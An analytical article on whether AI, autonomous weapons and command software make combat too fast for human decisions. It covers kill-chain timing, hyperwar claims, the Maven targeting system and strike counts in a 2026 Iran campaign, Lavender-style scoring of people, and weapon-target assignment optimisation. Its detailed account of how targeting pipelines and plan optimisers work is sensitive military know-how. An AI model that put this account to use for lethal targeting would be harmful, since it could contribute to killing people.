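# Machine-paced combat: how AI reasoning, autonomous robots and military decision software speed up war

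## What machine-paced combat means and where the idea came from

Machine-paced combat is fighting in which decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them. Armed forces are now combining three technologies that might bring it about: artificial intelligence (AI) that interprets data and makes plans, robots that can finish an attack without an operator, and command software that links sensors to weapons. Military writers have predicted something like it under several names since at least 2001, but have rarely explained how to recognise it.

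### The kill chain and the OODA loop

The kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target through identifying, approving and striking it to assessing the result. In an example with illustrative figures, a truck carrying a ballistic missile stops in a clearing, and its crew needs 20 minutes to raise the missile, fire it and drive away. A drone's camera detects the truck after 3 minutes. An analyst takes 8 minutes to establish that it is a launcher and not a fuel tanker, an officer takes 6 to check for civilians and approve the attack, and the weapon takes 7 to reach the clearing. It hits after 24 minutes, 4 minutes after the truck has left. In the last step, someone has to look at the clearing again to find out what the weapon hit.

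Detection and flight take 10 of the 20 minutes, which leaves 10 for two human steps that need 14. Those 10 minutes are the "time available" in the definition above, which is the window the target allows minus the time the other steps take. People need not be the cause of the delay, since a weapon that flew for 2 minutes instead of 7 would have brought this attack within the 20 minutes, just as a quicker analyst would.

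Militaries have long wanted to shorten the chain. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, an essay on the website of SSCI, an American technology company, traces this aim from the "reconnaissance-strike complex" of Soviet planners in the 1980s through the "network-centric warfare" of the 1990s to the Pentagon's "third offset strategy" of 2014. All three were names for the same plan, which was to connect sensors to shooters and so strike sooner.

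John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea, described combat as a repeating cycle called the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides, acts and then observes the result. Unlike a kill chain, which one side runs once against one target, the OODA loop repeats and includes the opponent. The launcher's crew is running a loop too, and if they hear the drone they may leave after 10 minutes instead of 20.

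Boyd first concluded from dogfights that the pilot who went through the loop faster won. Raska (2025) recounts in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that in his later briefings Boyd treated orientation as the core of the loop and held that the real advantage lay in disrupting the enemy's understanding of events, not in speed alone. If the crew has parked an inflatable dummy in the clearing, for example, a five-minute kill chain would only waste the weapon on it sooner. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that US forces, in the rush to act first, are giving up "the reflection and adaptability of the circle for the velocity of the arrow."

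### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one case takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of cases a force handles per hour or day. People often quote one as if it were the other.

A force can double its strikes per day without deciding any single case faster, so a count of strikes is weak evidence about how long anyone had to think. If each target takes one analyst two hours, a targeting cell with ten desks staffed around the clock completes 120 targets a day. With twenty desks it completes 240, and each target still takes two hours. By Little's law in queueing theory, throughput in a steady state equals the number of cases in progress divided by the latency, or time per case (ten cases over two hours makes five an hour). Software that works through many images at once can raise the number in progress just as extra desks do.

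A large number of targets can still leave a person short of time. If all 240 targets go to a single duty post for approval, the officer there has six minutes for each, however long the targets would have stayed put. According to another War Room article, people in that position can be expected to bundle decisions, defer too much to the AI's recommendations, or change the system's settings without permission. Such deference is an effect of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The commander created this shortage of time by wanting 240 strikes with one approver, and a second approver would double the time available for each target. More approvers would not have caught the launcher, because that case had a time limit that didn't depend on the number of targets.

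### Faster work, impossible deadlines, absent people

Discussions of the subject tend to run together three conditions that the launcher can pull apart.

In one, software helps people work faster. A program that recognises launchers cuts identification from 8 minutes to 1. The attack now takes 17 minutes, with three to spare, and the officer still has the full six minutes to decide properly whether to approve it.

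The enemy crew then learns to fire and leave within 12 minutes. Detection, identification and flight take 11 minutes, which leaves one minute for an approval that takes the officer six. Combat is machine-paced in the strict sense only when, as here, a person cannot meet the deadline. Whether a person can meet it depends on the available tools as well as the enemy, since a better display might cut the officer's six minutes to one.

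Combat without people is a separate matter from machine-paced combat. The commander could send a drone to circle over the area with permission to attack any launcher it recognises. This is delegation, which means giving a machine a decision that a person used to make. An impossible deadline does not force the commander to delegate. The commander could let the launcher go, or could keep the officer in place to approve in one minute what takes six to check, though the human decision would then be mostly a formality. Delegation also happens without any such deadline. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Ukrainian firms that give drones autonomy for the last stretch of an attack because Russian jamming cuts the radio link, even though the operator may have plenty of time to decide.

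The machines also differ. The program that recognises launchers is a decision-support system, software that processes data and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. Such systems date from the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from data. Wood and colleagues place them mostly in the observe and orient stages of Boyd's loop, where they turn raw intelligence into a picture of the situation. They can also help with the decide stage by generating and ranking courses of action, which are alternative plans that specify the forces, routes and timing for a military task.

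An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several that the United States and other countries have fielded for decades, including the Phalanx gun, which protects ships, and the Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it finds a target. A drone with target lock does not meet this definition, because a person chooses its target. Target lock is onboard guidance that carries the drone to that target even if the radio link fails.

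For weapons of limited autonomy, Wood and colleagues are mainly concerned about whether the weapon reliably recognises the right target. For software that nominates targets, they worry more that people may let its recommendations decide whom to kill, while formally making the choice themselves. Decision support can therefore weaken human control even when no autonomous weapons are used.

A human is "in the loop" if nothing is attacked until a person approves it, and "on the loop" if the machine acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters when the person can't decide in time. Suppose an officer needs six minutes to tell whether a truck is a missile launcher or a fuel tanker, but has only one. With the officer in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire, and a launcher would escape. With the officer on the loop, the weapon fires even if the truck is a tanker. A veto is useful only if the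 person can understand the case before the machine acts. Some people still favor having humans on the loop because it removes the wait for approval. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, proposes moving people from inside the decision cycle to a supervisory position above it.

### From Adams to hyperwar

Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, finds that analysts were predicting in the 1960s, before any of this software existed, that people would matter less in battle. The air war over Vietnam undercut that view. By Raska's account, the American AIM-7 Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12 percent of the time, and realistic pilot training at the Top Gun school, which the US Navy set up in 1969, dramatically improved the Navy's results.

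The argument about pace in particular owes much to Adams (2001), *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an essay in the Army War College's quarterly *Parameters*. Thomas Adams argued that coming weapons would be too fast, small and numerous, and the battlefield too complex, for people to direct. He expected information systems to add more data than anyone could absorb. People might keep authority in name while automated systems made the important decisions.

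Speed is only one of the causes in Adams's argument. The others, large numbers of weapons and large amounts of data, are throughput problems that more staff or better software may relieve. Only a short engagement sets a deadline that extra staff cannot extend. Adams treated these pressures together and gave no threshold at which human direction would fail, so almost any growth in automation could seem to confirm the argument.

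By 2016 senior Pentagon officials disagreed in public about machine-paced combat. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that people working with machines would make better decisions than machines alone. Frank Kendall, who oversaw weapons buying, answered that Work might be right but said he did not know "how long it will be true," as Breaking Defense (2016) reported. Kendall feared that other countries would have comparable autonomous systems and use them more ruthlessly.

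China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also debated the idea. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) drew on a wide range of Chinese-language military sources and found that some writers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting while people planned and administered.

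Kania cautions that the PLA was at an early stage of "speculation and experimentation" with AI, had no formal strategy for it that she could identify, and probably had no consensus on taking people out of the loop. She also saw that Chinese commanders like to centralise decisions and often distrust subordinates, which might encourage them to use software to bypass those subordinates, or might make them just as unwilling to hand authority to a machine. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will be unable to keep up.

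According to Kania, the Chinese writers' main inspiration was the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. The match is also a poor guide to pace. It showed that a machine could choose better moves than a master, but it didn't test whether a person would run out of time against one, since Go players take turns and both see the whole board. The Chinese writers also put no number on the "singularity" and didn't list the operations it would affect. Kania later noted that PLA authors use even their central term, "intelligentised" warfare, somewhat inconsistently. In October 2025, Nouwens judged in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that it was impossible to measure from public data how far the PLA has integrated AI.

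The best-known name for the idea, hyperwar, is American. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who headed the AI company SparkCognition, published the article *On Hyperwar* in 2017. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes the article's definition of hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that each cycle becomes nearly instantaneous.

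Husain and Allen explain the mechanism in their later book. A person can make only so many decisions before needing rest, but software is easy to copy, so the supply of decisions becomes practically unlimited. The copies can also act together. They could mass scattered drones at one point, strike before the enemy reinforces it, and disperse. By repeating this, a small force could defeat a much larger one. Remote control would be too slow, because the delay on the link already makes high-speed air combat difficult. As evidence of the human limit, they cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges whose rulings suffer when they are short of glucose. That evidence concerns fatigue and is little help in judging what a rested officer can do in ten seconds.

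Husain (2021) later gave a more concrete example in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*. He imagines software that divides the battlefield into cells and calculates which side could bring more force to bear in each cell during each span of time. The software then searches for the smallest movement of its own side's units that would do the most damage. He argues that no commander could follow thousands of such calculations as they change. He is surely right, but the difficulty is the number of calculations more than the speed of the decision. Even if staff need software to do the calculations, they may still have an hour to choose among the resulting plans.

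Husain and Allen never settled how much of a war people would leave to machines. In an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain spoke of shrinking the OODA cycle "to nothingness" and of a loop so tight that people could hardly stay in it "in most places". He also said that the choice to start hostilities rests with people, and that pulling the trigger might require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. A year later, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, he and Allen attributed the speed almost equally to AI analysis of intelligence and AI decision support, and left the human role open. In *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), a talk to a US defence audience, Allen defined hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technologies,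 a definition broad enough to include the machine gun.

Because the concept is so loose, it is easy to confirm. Husain wrote in 2021 that most of the scenarios in the hyperwar book had already come to pass, citing the drone attack on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq and China's conversion of old J-6 and J-7 fighters into drones. Both examples involve aircraft without pilots, but neither shows a decision that had to be made faster than a person could make it. The oil facility was a fixed target, unlike a mobile missile launcher, which can move before it is hit.

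Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that command is a calculation a machine can do sooner. The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* sets against the hyperwar thesis, holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation." Johnson, in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, goes further and argues that the spread of AI will make human judgement in strategic decisions more important. These objections apply to the broader versions of the prediction. They matter less to the narrow one in The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, because good judgement does not give an officer more time to decide. That piece leaves planning, intelligence analysis and logistics to people and claims only that the gap in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive in certain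 settings.

### A claim that evidence could contradict

The prediction can be tested only if it names a decision, a time limit and a cause. One version would be that, in recent wars, AI, autonomous robots and command software have left people too little time for some decisions that recur in both attack and defence. The time available is what the enemy allows, minus what the rest of the kill chain takes. It is too short if a trained person with current tools cannot decide within it and still check adequately. Checking can count as adequate if the person catches about as many errors as they would unhurried, which an experiment can measure.

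Several findings would count against it:

- Timed records show people deciding within the window and making no more mistakes than usual.
- Most of the delay lies in the weapon's flight or in getting a sensor overhead, so that removing the person saves little.
- Strikes per day have risen while the time people have for each case has not fallen.
- Commanders could have waited at little cost, and the hurry came from a quota or a habit.

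Navies accepted decades ago that guns may need to fire automatically to shoot down incoming missiles, but whether combat is also becoming too fast for the people who choose targets and plan attacks is still disputed. The claim that it is would gain support if attacks regularly failed because a person had to approve them and succeeded when nobody did. It would also gain support if approvers missed planted errors under time pressure but caught them when given longer. A strike that no person approved is not enough by itself, since jamming or a shortage of operators can also lead to one. Another automatic anti-missile gun would add little because that use is already accepted.

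## Software that finds targets, and the pace of the 2026 strikes on Iran

The Maven Smart System is the main software that American headquarters use to find targets, choose among them and pass them to the units that attack. It is a decision-support system, so a person formally approves each attack. US forces relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials have since cited the campaign's strike counts as evidence that AI speeds up war, but the number of targets an air force can hit in a day depends on more than software.

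### From drone video to 100,000 users

Project Maven, which produced the software, started in 2017 to address the narrow problem that American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching the footage for tiny anomalies. Satellites have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

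Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who had argued for teams of people and machines, signed the memo that set up the project and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it and is still the main contractor.

Cukor wanted to connect intelligence analysts more closely with the people who fire weapons, and he found that the army's XVIII Airborne Corps wanted the same. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the corps and at least 21 companies built the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, revising the software every 90 days. The first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira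 and Probasco, 2026). One soldier said early on that AI for artillery didn't work. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting.

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon research official as saying that the number passed 100,000 during the conflict with Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The user figures show how widely the Pentagon has handed out accounts, but they are a poor guide to how many people choose targets, since the Pentagon also uses the system for work such as tracking readiness and recruitment.

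### A target's path through the system

The truck with the ballistic missile, parked in its clearing, can serve to follow the steps.

The software first brings data from many sources together on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS. Such sources include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents, many of them in formats that other systems can't read. People decide where to point the sensors, and the software can't recognise a launcher in a place nobody has photographed.

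Computer-vision models, which are programs trained on labelled pictures to recognise kinds of object, scan the images. If a model detects something that resembles a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. Automating detection probably saves analysts the most drudgery, but a change in the weather can make the models less accurate. Probasco found that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed this during their exercises, and that users sometimes switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped.

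Fusion means combining reports about the same thing. If the camera has found a truck, a radar has picked up a vehicle at the same spot, and someone nearby has made a radio call, the software can match the three by place and time and show them together. Cukor recalled in 2026 that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. That figure is only an offhand recollection, but if it were accurate, software that did all the collecting would let the same staff handle about 33 times as many cases without thinking any faster.

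People still have to judge whether the reports concern the same truck and whether they are independent, because two feeds that repeat the same mistake look like confirmation. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars, describes a fictional attack based on technology in current use. In it, an analyst cannot read the dialect of an intercepted text message and has to trust the machine translation because the duty translator is away.

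After fusion, someone nominates the truck, or formally proposes it as a target. The software can supply the location, pictures and other evidence. Staff then have to establish that the target is lawful and valid. An image of a building, for instance, may not show who is inside or what they use it for now.

Ranking puts the nominated targets in order. A launcher that is about to fire should come before an empty barracks, and software can sort thousands of entries by a rule like this in an instant. Commanders set the priorities, and if they set them badly, the software will apply the mistake to the whole list.

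The system also matches targets to weapons. An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could attack the truck and ranks them by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they need, and a person picks one. This works well for a single target with several armed units nearby. Planning a day of air strikes is much harder, because each attack may also need a suitable crew, refuelling aircraft, escorts and radio frequencies.

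The software sends the request up the chain of command for approval. Once a person approves it, the system can send the target's details and the order to fire straight to an artillery unit, without staff retyping them as they used to. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of CENTCOM, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise disputes that AI removed people from the Iran strikes or that officers approved them in seconds. Neither source gives the time an actual approval took, so it could have been ten seconds or an hour.

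The last step is to assess what each strike damaged. The system stores reports of the damage, but a sensor first has to look at the target site again. During the Iran campaign, many of the available drones and other sensors were searching for missile launchers, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged that collecting information on the results took time. Faster software at the start of the process lengthens this delay if it produces more strikes to assess with the same sensors.

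Much of the time Maven saves seems to come from faster handoffs between steps. Stanley said in March 2026 that the work used to involve eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections by hand from one to the next.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measurement of Maven's effect, that 20 people now do the work of 2,000, comes from a short passage in Probasco's 2024 study. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell handled urgent targets, and many people regard it as the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members."

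The figure of 20 covers only the members of the corps's cell, while the 2,000 includes staff who supported the 2003 cell. The corps's cell had supporters too, including the companies' engineers, some of whom sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The corps was also working against practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Probasco deliberately left out operational details because the system was in use, so the study has no figures for how many targets either cell handled, how long each took or how often the staff got one wrong. In the twenty years between the two cells, armies also gained much besides AI, including better access to commercial satellite images.

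Later versions omit these qualifications. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. The saving in staff is probably large even if these figures are imprecise, because they differ by a factor of a hundred. But the saving is in labour, and if the two cells performed equally well, a target may have moved through the corps's cell no faster than through the one in 2003.

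The army's leaders hope that Maven will next let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting each choice to attack or dismiss a target as a decision. Maven has eased a shortage of staff, but 20 people working at that pace would each have only 72 seconds per decision.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used software to generate targets on a large scale before the campaign against Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer in November 2026, mentions that Israel has for years used Gospel, Lavender and other systems to combine intelligence and recommend targets. Press investigations during the war in Gaza reported that Gospel nominated buildings as targets and Lavender scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

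In Airwars' fictional example of such a score, the software rates every resident of a town from 1 to 10, based on phone calls, online contacts and movements past cameras. It classes anyone who scores 7 or more as a member of the enemy force, and an analyst reviews the evidence and confirms or rejects the result.

Fighters are rare, so a list of suspected fighters can contain mostly civilians. Suppose a town has 50,000 adults, including 500 fighters, and a score of seven or more catches 90 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of the civilians. The list then contains 450 fighters and 990 civilians. Lowering the threshold to six might catch 95 percent of the fighters and 5 percent of the civilians, or 475 fighters and 2,475 civilians. The list roughly doubles in length but gains only 25 fighters. These percentages are invented, but the problem is general. A jump in such a system's output may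 mean that someone has lowered the threshold, which leaves the analysts who review the list with far more mistakes to find.

Most of the target types CENTCOM listed in Iran were objects and installations, such as air-defence systems, missile sites, ships and weapons factories. A picture of a radar is fairly direct evidence that the radar exists, but a man's membership in an armed group is an inference from his calls and acquaintances. Maven's record in Iran is therefore little help in judging Lavender, and vice versa.

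### The strike counts

Caine announced on 2 March 2026 that American forces had hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to the transcript in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Cooper soon reported nearly 2,000 in under 100 hours. The final tally was more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). On average, American forces hit a new target every 86 seconds on the first day, every 2.9 minutes over the first 96 hours and every 4.2 minutes over the whole campaign.

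These intervals don't measure how long anyone had to make a decision. By Little's law, a force that spends three days preparing each target and hits 1,000 a day needs 3,000 targets in preparation at any one time. A rate of one strike every 86 seconds is therefore compatible with either three days of thought about each target or almost none.

The pace also recovered, which the falling averages don't show. Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026) reproduces the briefing in which Caine gave a total of more than 2,000 at hour 103. CENTCOM gave later totals in posts such as the one in Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) and in successive editions of its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Subtracting each total from the next gives the pace in each period.

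| Period | New targets | Targets per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Hour 24 to hour 103 | 1,000 | about 300 | 4.7 minutes |
| Hour 103 to day 10 | 3,000 | about 530 | 2.7 minutes |
| Day 10 to day 13 | 1,000 | about 330 | 4.3 minutes |
| Day 13 to day 29 | 5,000 | about 310 | 4.6 minutes |
| Day 29 to day 38 | 2,000 | about 220 | 6.5 minutes |

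Officials gave most of these totals as round minimums, so the rows are approximate, especially the one that covers only three days. The drop after the first day and the rise after hour 103 are too large for rounding to explain easily.

The first day was exceptional because the strikes had been prepared in advance. More than 100 aircraft took off in a single coordinated wave, ships fired Tomahawk missiles, and ground units launched long-range weapons. A force can carry out an attack like that only once before its aircraft have to return to refuel and rearm. For the next few days, most strikes still relied on expensive long-range missiles fired from beyond the reach of Iran's air defences.

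At hour 103 Caine announced that aircraft would now fly over Iran and drop guided bombs. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States had a nearly unlimited supply of them. Over the next six days the pace rose by roughly three-quarters. It later fell again, presumably at least partly because the most obvious targets were gone.

The number of targets also stayed close to the number of flights. CENTCOM counted more than 9,000 of each by 24 March, Rudaw reported, and more than 11,000 of each in its next fact sheet four days later. After a month the totals were 12,300 targets and 13,000 flights, according to Kurdistan24. These figures are at most weak evidence that the supply of aircraft set the pace, because planners may have scheduled only as many flights as they had targets ready, and not every combat flight carries bombs.

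It is also unclear what CENTCOM counts as a target. Cooper spoke of just over 2,000 munitions in the first 100 hours, but Caine had said at hour 57 that US forces had already delivered "tens of thousands of pieces" of ordnance. They were almost certainly counting different things. Hegseth reported more than 800 strikes on the last night alone, yet the official total was "13,000+" in CENTCOM's 6 April fact sheet and still "more than 13,000" two days later. The total also doesn't show whether each target was the right one, which reporters were already asking in the first week about the girls' school at Minab.

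Comparisons with earlier wars are even less precise. Hegseth said on 4 March that the campaign had delivered twice the air power of "shock and awe", the opening of the 2003 war in Iraq. He gave no target count for 2003 and did not compare the campaign with the 1991 Gulf War, and "air power" could mean flights, bombs or tonnage. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) similarly puts the first day's tempo at more than double that of the opening phase in 2003. CSIS, however, calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

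The doubling and the tenfold increase are hard to reconcile. If American forces in 2003 struck at roughly half the pace of 2026, then 1,000 targets a day cannot be ten times what was possible without Maven. The doubling is more credible because two sources with different purposes give it, though Kane and Chaudhry may have taken it from the Pentagon. If the two campaigns had otherwise been equal, AI could account for at most a doubling of the first day's pace compared with 2003.

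### How much of the pace came from AI

The attack could start quickly with little fast decision-making because staff had planned much of it in advance. Caine described it as the product of months, and in some cases years, of planning against "this particular target set". Hundreds of the first targets were on lists before the war began. Radars, headquarters and missile factories seldom move, so staff could choose the weapon and check for civilians long before anyone gave the order.

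AI may have helped to write the target lists. According to Gungor (2026), The Washington Post reported in March that the Pentagon had used Maven and Anthropic's AI model Claude while planning the attacks, and that Maven had identified possible targets and given their coordinates. Kane and Chaudhry go further, writing that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is hard to reconcile with Caine's account of long preparation, unless the software mainly updated and reordered targets that planners already had. Either way, most of the work that made the first day so fast took place before the strikes, when there was less time pressure.

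The size of the force, rather than software, is another possible explanation for the pace of the strikes. Cooper said the operation involved 200 fighter aircraft, two aircraft carriers and more than 50,000 troops, according to Israel National News. He called it the largest American buildup in the Middle East in a generation. A quarter of those aircraft could not have struck 1,000 targets in a day, whatever software they used.

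Iran's weakened defences also help explain the pace of the strikes. Cyber and space units disrupted Iranian sensors and communications before the first weapons arrived, and Caine claimed local air superiority within 57 hours. By the end of the campaign, US forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air-defence systems. The rise in pace after hour 103 is the closest the record comes to a natural experiment, because Maven was in use both before and after it. The announced change was that aircraft could fly over their targets and drop bombs that were in plentiful supply, and the number of targets per day rose from about 300 to about 530. More aircraft were arriving in the same week, so weaker defences can't account for the whole increase, but the software doesn't obviously explain it.

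Planned air strikes still follow a slow timetable. The standard American cycle takes 72 hours, a length that dates from the Vietnam War, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Commanders set objectives in the first 12 hours, and staff develop and rank targets over the next 24. Matching targets to weapons and aircraft takes 30 hours and overlaps with the ranking stage. Writing the detailed orders takes another six hours, and the flying starts 12 hours after that. Staff have recently done much of the target work in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend AI for these tasks, and they found no Air Force tool that manages the whole process.

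Their account describes doctrine, and CENTCOM may have moved faster in Iran. But about 9,000 of the 13,000 targets, or roughly 70 percent, were not "dynamic", the Pentagon's term for targets that first appear when aircraft are already in the air. Staff probably had hours or days for most of those 9,000.

Officials describe much larger gains in speed. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that Maven and a companion data system had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the same testimony, Stanley said the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. A change from one day to one second is a factor of 86,400, while a change from one week to one hour is a factor of 168. The two claims may concern different steps, but Stanley doesn't say where the clock starts or stops. A search through images could well take seconds now, but a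 planned air strike takes longer, if only because the aircraft has to fly to the target.

Stanley gave AI its most specific credit in a sworn declaration to a court. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI, which makes the AI model Grok, over 27 gas turbines in Mississippi that power xAI's data centres. The Justice Department filed the declaration to support its request that the court dismiss the suit. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI data* (2026) reports that Stanley said US forces had delivered over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in the first four days, and called this a testament to the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok had made possible.

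The declaration was meant to persuade a judge that a setback for xAI would harm national security, so Stanley had a strong reason to make Grok's contribution look large. He did not explain what operators had used Grok for or give a baseline for the increase in efficiency. The strike count was not new evidence, since Cooper had announced almost the same numbers in March. A month before the declaration, Stanley had credited Maven with the campaign's results in testimony that did not mention Grok, and CSIS names Claude as the language model inside Maven up to that time. Operators may have used both models, but the declaration is weak evidence that AI set the pace of the strikes and even weaker evidence that Grok did.

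AI's contribution to speed looks more plausible in two places, one of which is the delivery of warnings. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute. Unlike Stanley, he named the step that got faster and gave a time before and after. However, the messages warned crews about dangers to themselves and did not choose targets for them to attack.

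The other is the 4,000 dynamic targets, which came to about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the normal system can handle only a limited number of these because commanders hold back few aircraft for them. They are also the targets most like the launcher in the clearing. Software that searched hundreds of feeds at once may well have found targets that analysts would have missed or found too late. But aircraft could circle over Iran at little risk, so they would have caught more of these targets even with the old tools. The Pentagon's total does not separate the two effects.

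## Software and language models that plan operations

After choosing a target, staff must work out courses of action for attacking it. In US Air Force experiments in 2025, software produced these plans in seconds, while officers took 15 minutes or more, and the best tool also made far fewer errors than the officers. The test conditions favored the software in some ways, so the smaller gain that one crew described in 2026 is probably a better guide to what a working staff would see.

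### How software produces a course of action

The software needs the commander's intent, which is a statement of what the commander wants to achieve and which risks are acceptable. It also needs data on the positions, fuel and weapons of the available forces, and tables of each weapon's chance of defeating each kind of target.

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an official account of one experiment, divides the work that follows into separate functions. The software first recommends what to do about a target, such as bombing or jamming a radar. It then ranks the weapons or other means that could do this. Finally, it adds the support the best-ranked weapon needs during the attack, such as refuelling aircraft, and repeats this for the next weapon on the list.

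The ranking is harder than it looks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the missile launcher in the clearing is worth 10 points to the commander and a nearby radar is worth 8. Aircraft A has an 80 percent chance of destroying the launcher and a 70 percent chance of destroying the radar. Aircraft B's chances are 60 and 20 percent. The obvious plan sends A, the better aircraft, to attack the launcher and B to attack the radar, for an expected 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 points. Swapping the two aircraft gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 11.6. If both attack the launcher, it survives only if both miss, so the plan is worth (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) × 10 = 9.2.

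Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In general form, the software looks for the assignment that minimises the value left standing,

Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends weapon i to target j and 0 if not. Two aircraft and two targets allow four assignments. Twenty aircraft and twenty targets allow about 10²⁶, too many for any computer to try one by one. Optimisation software therefore discards whole families of plans that can't beat the best one so far, or starts with a decent plan and improves it by swaps.

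The software rejects plans that break a constraint. For example, an aircraft may lack the fuel for the route, or two aircraft may need the same tanker at the same minute. The officer then receives the remaining plans in order of score.

That order depends heavily on how someone turned the commander's intent into numbers. If the radar is worth 4 points instead of 8, the best plan is to send both aircraft against the launcher. A staff officer who enters the wrong value gets a different plan, with no sign of the error on the screen.

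### Where optimisers and language models go wrong

An optimiser reliably handles the data in its tables, but unlike a person, it won't consider a missing factor such as the weather. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that in 2025 some tools produced inaccurate answers because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data.

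A language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Its strengths are nearly the opposite of those of conventional planning software. It can read a commander's intent in ordinary prose, take account of a remark in a chat log and write a plan in the format staff expect. But on its own, it can't guarantee that the plan respects the constraints. It may invent a missile's range or drop a condition such as "not before the convoy has left". These errors are harder to find because the plan still reads well.

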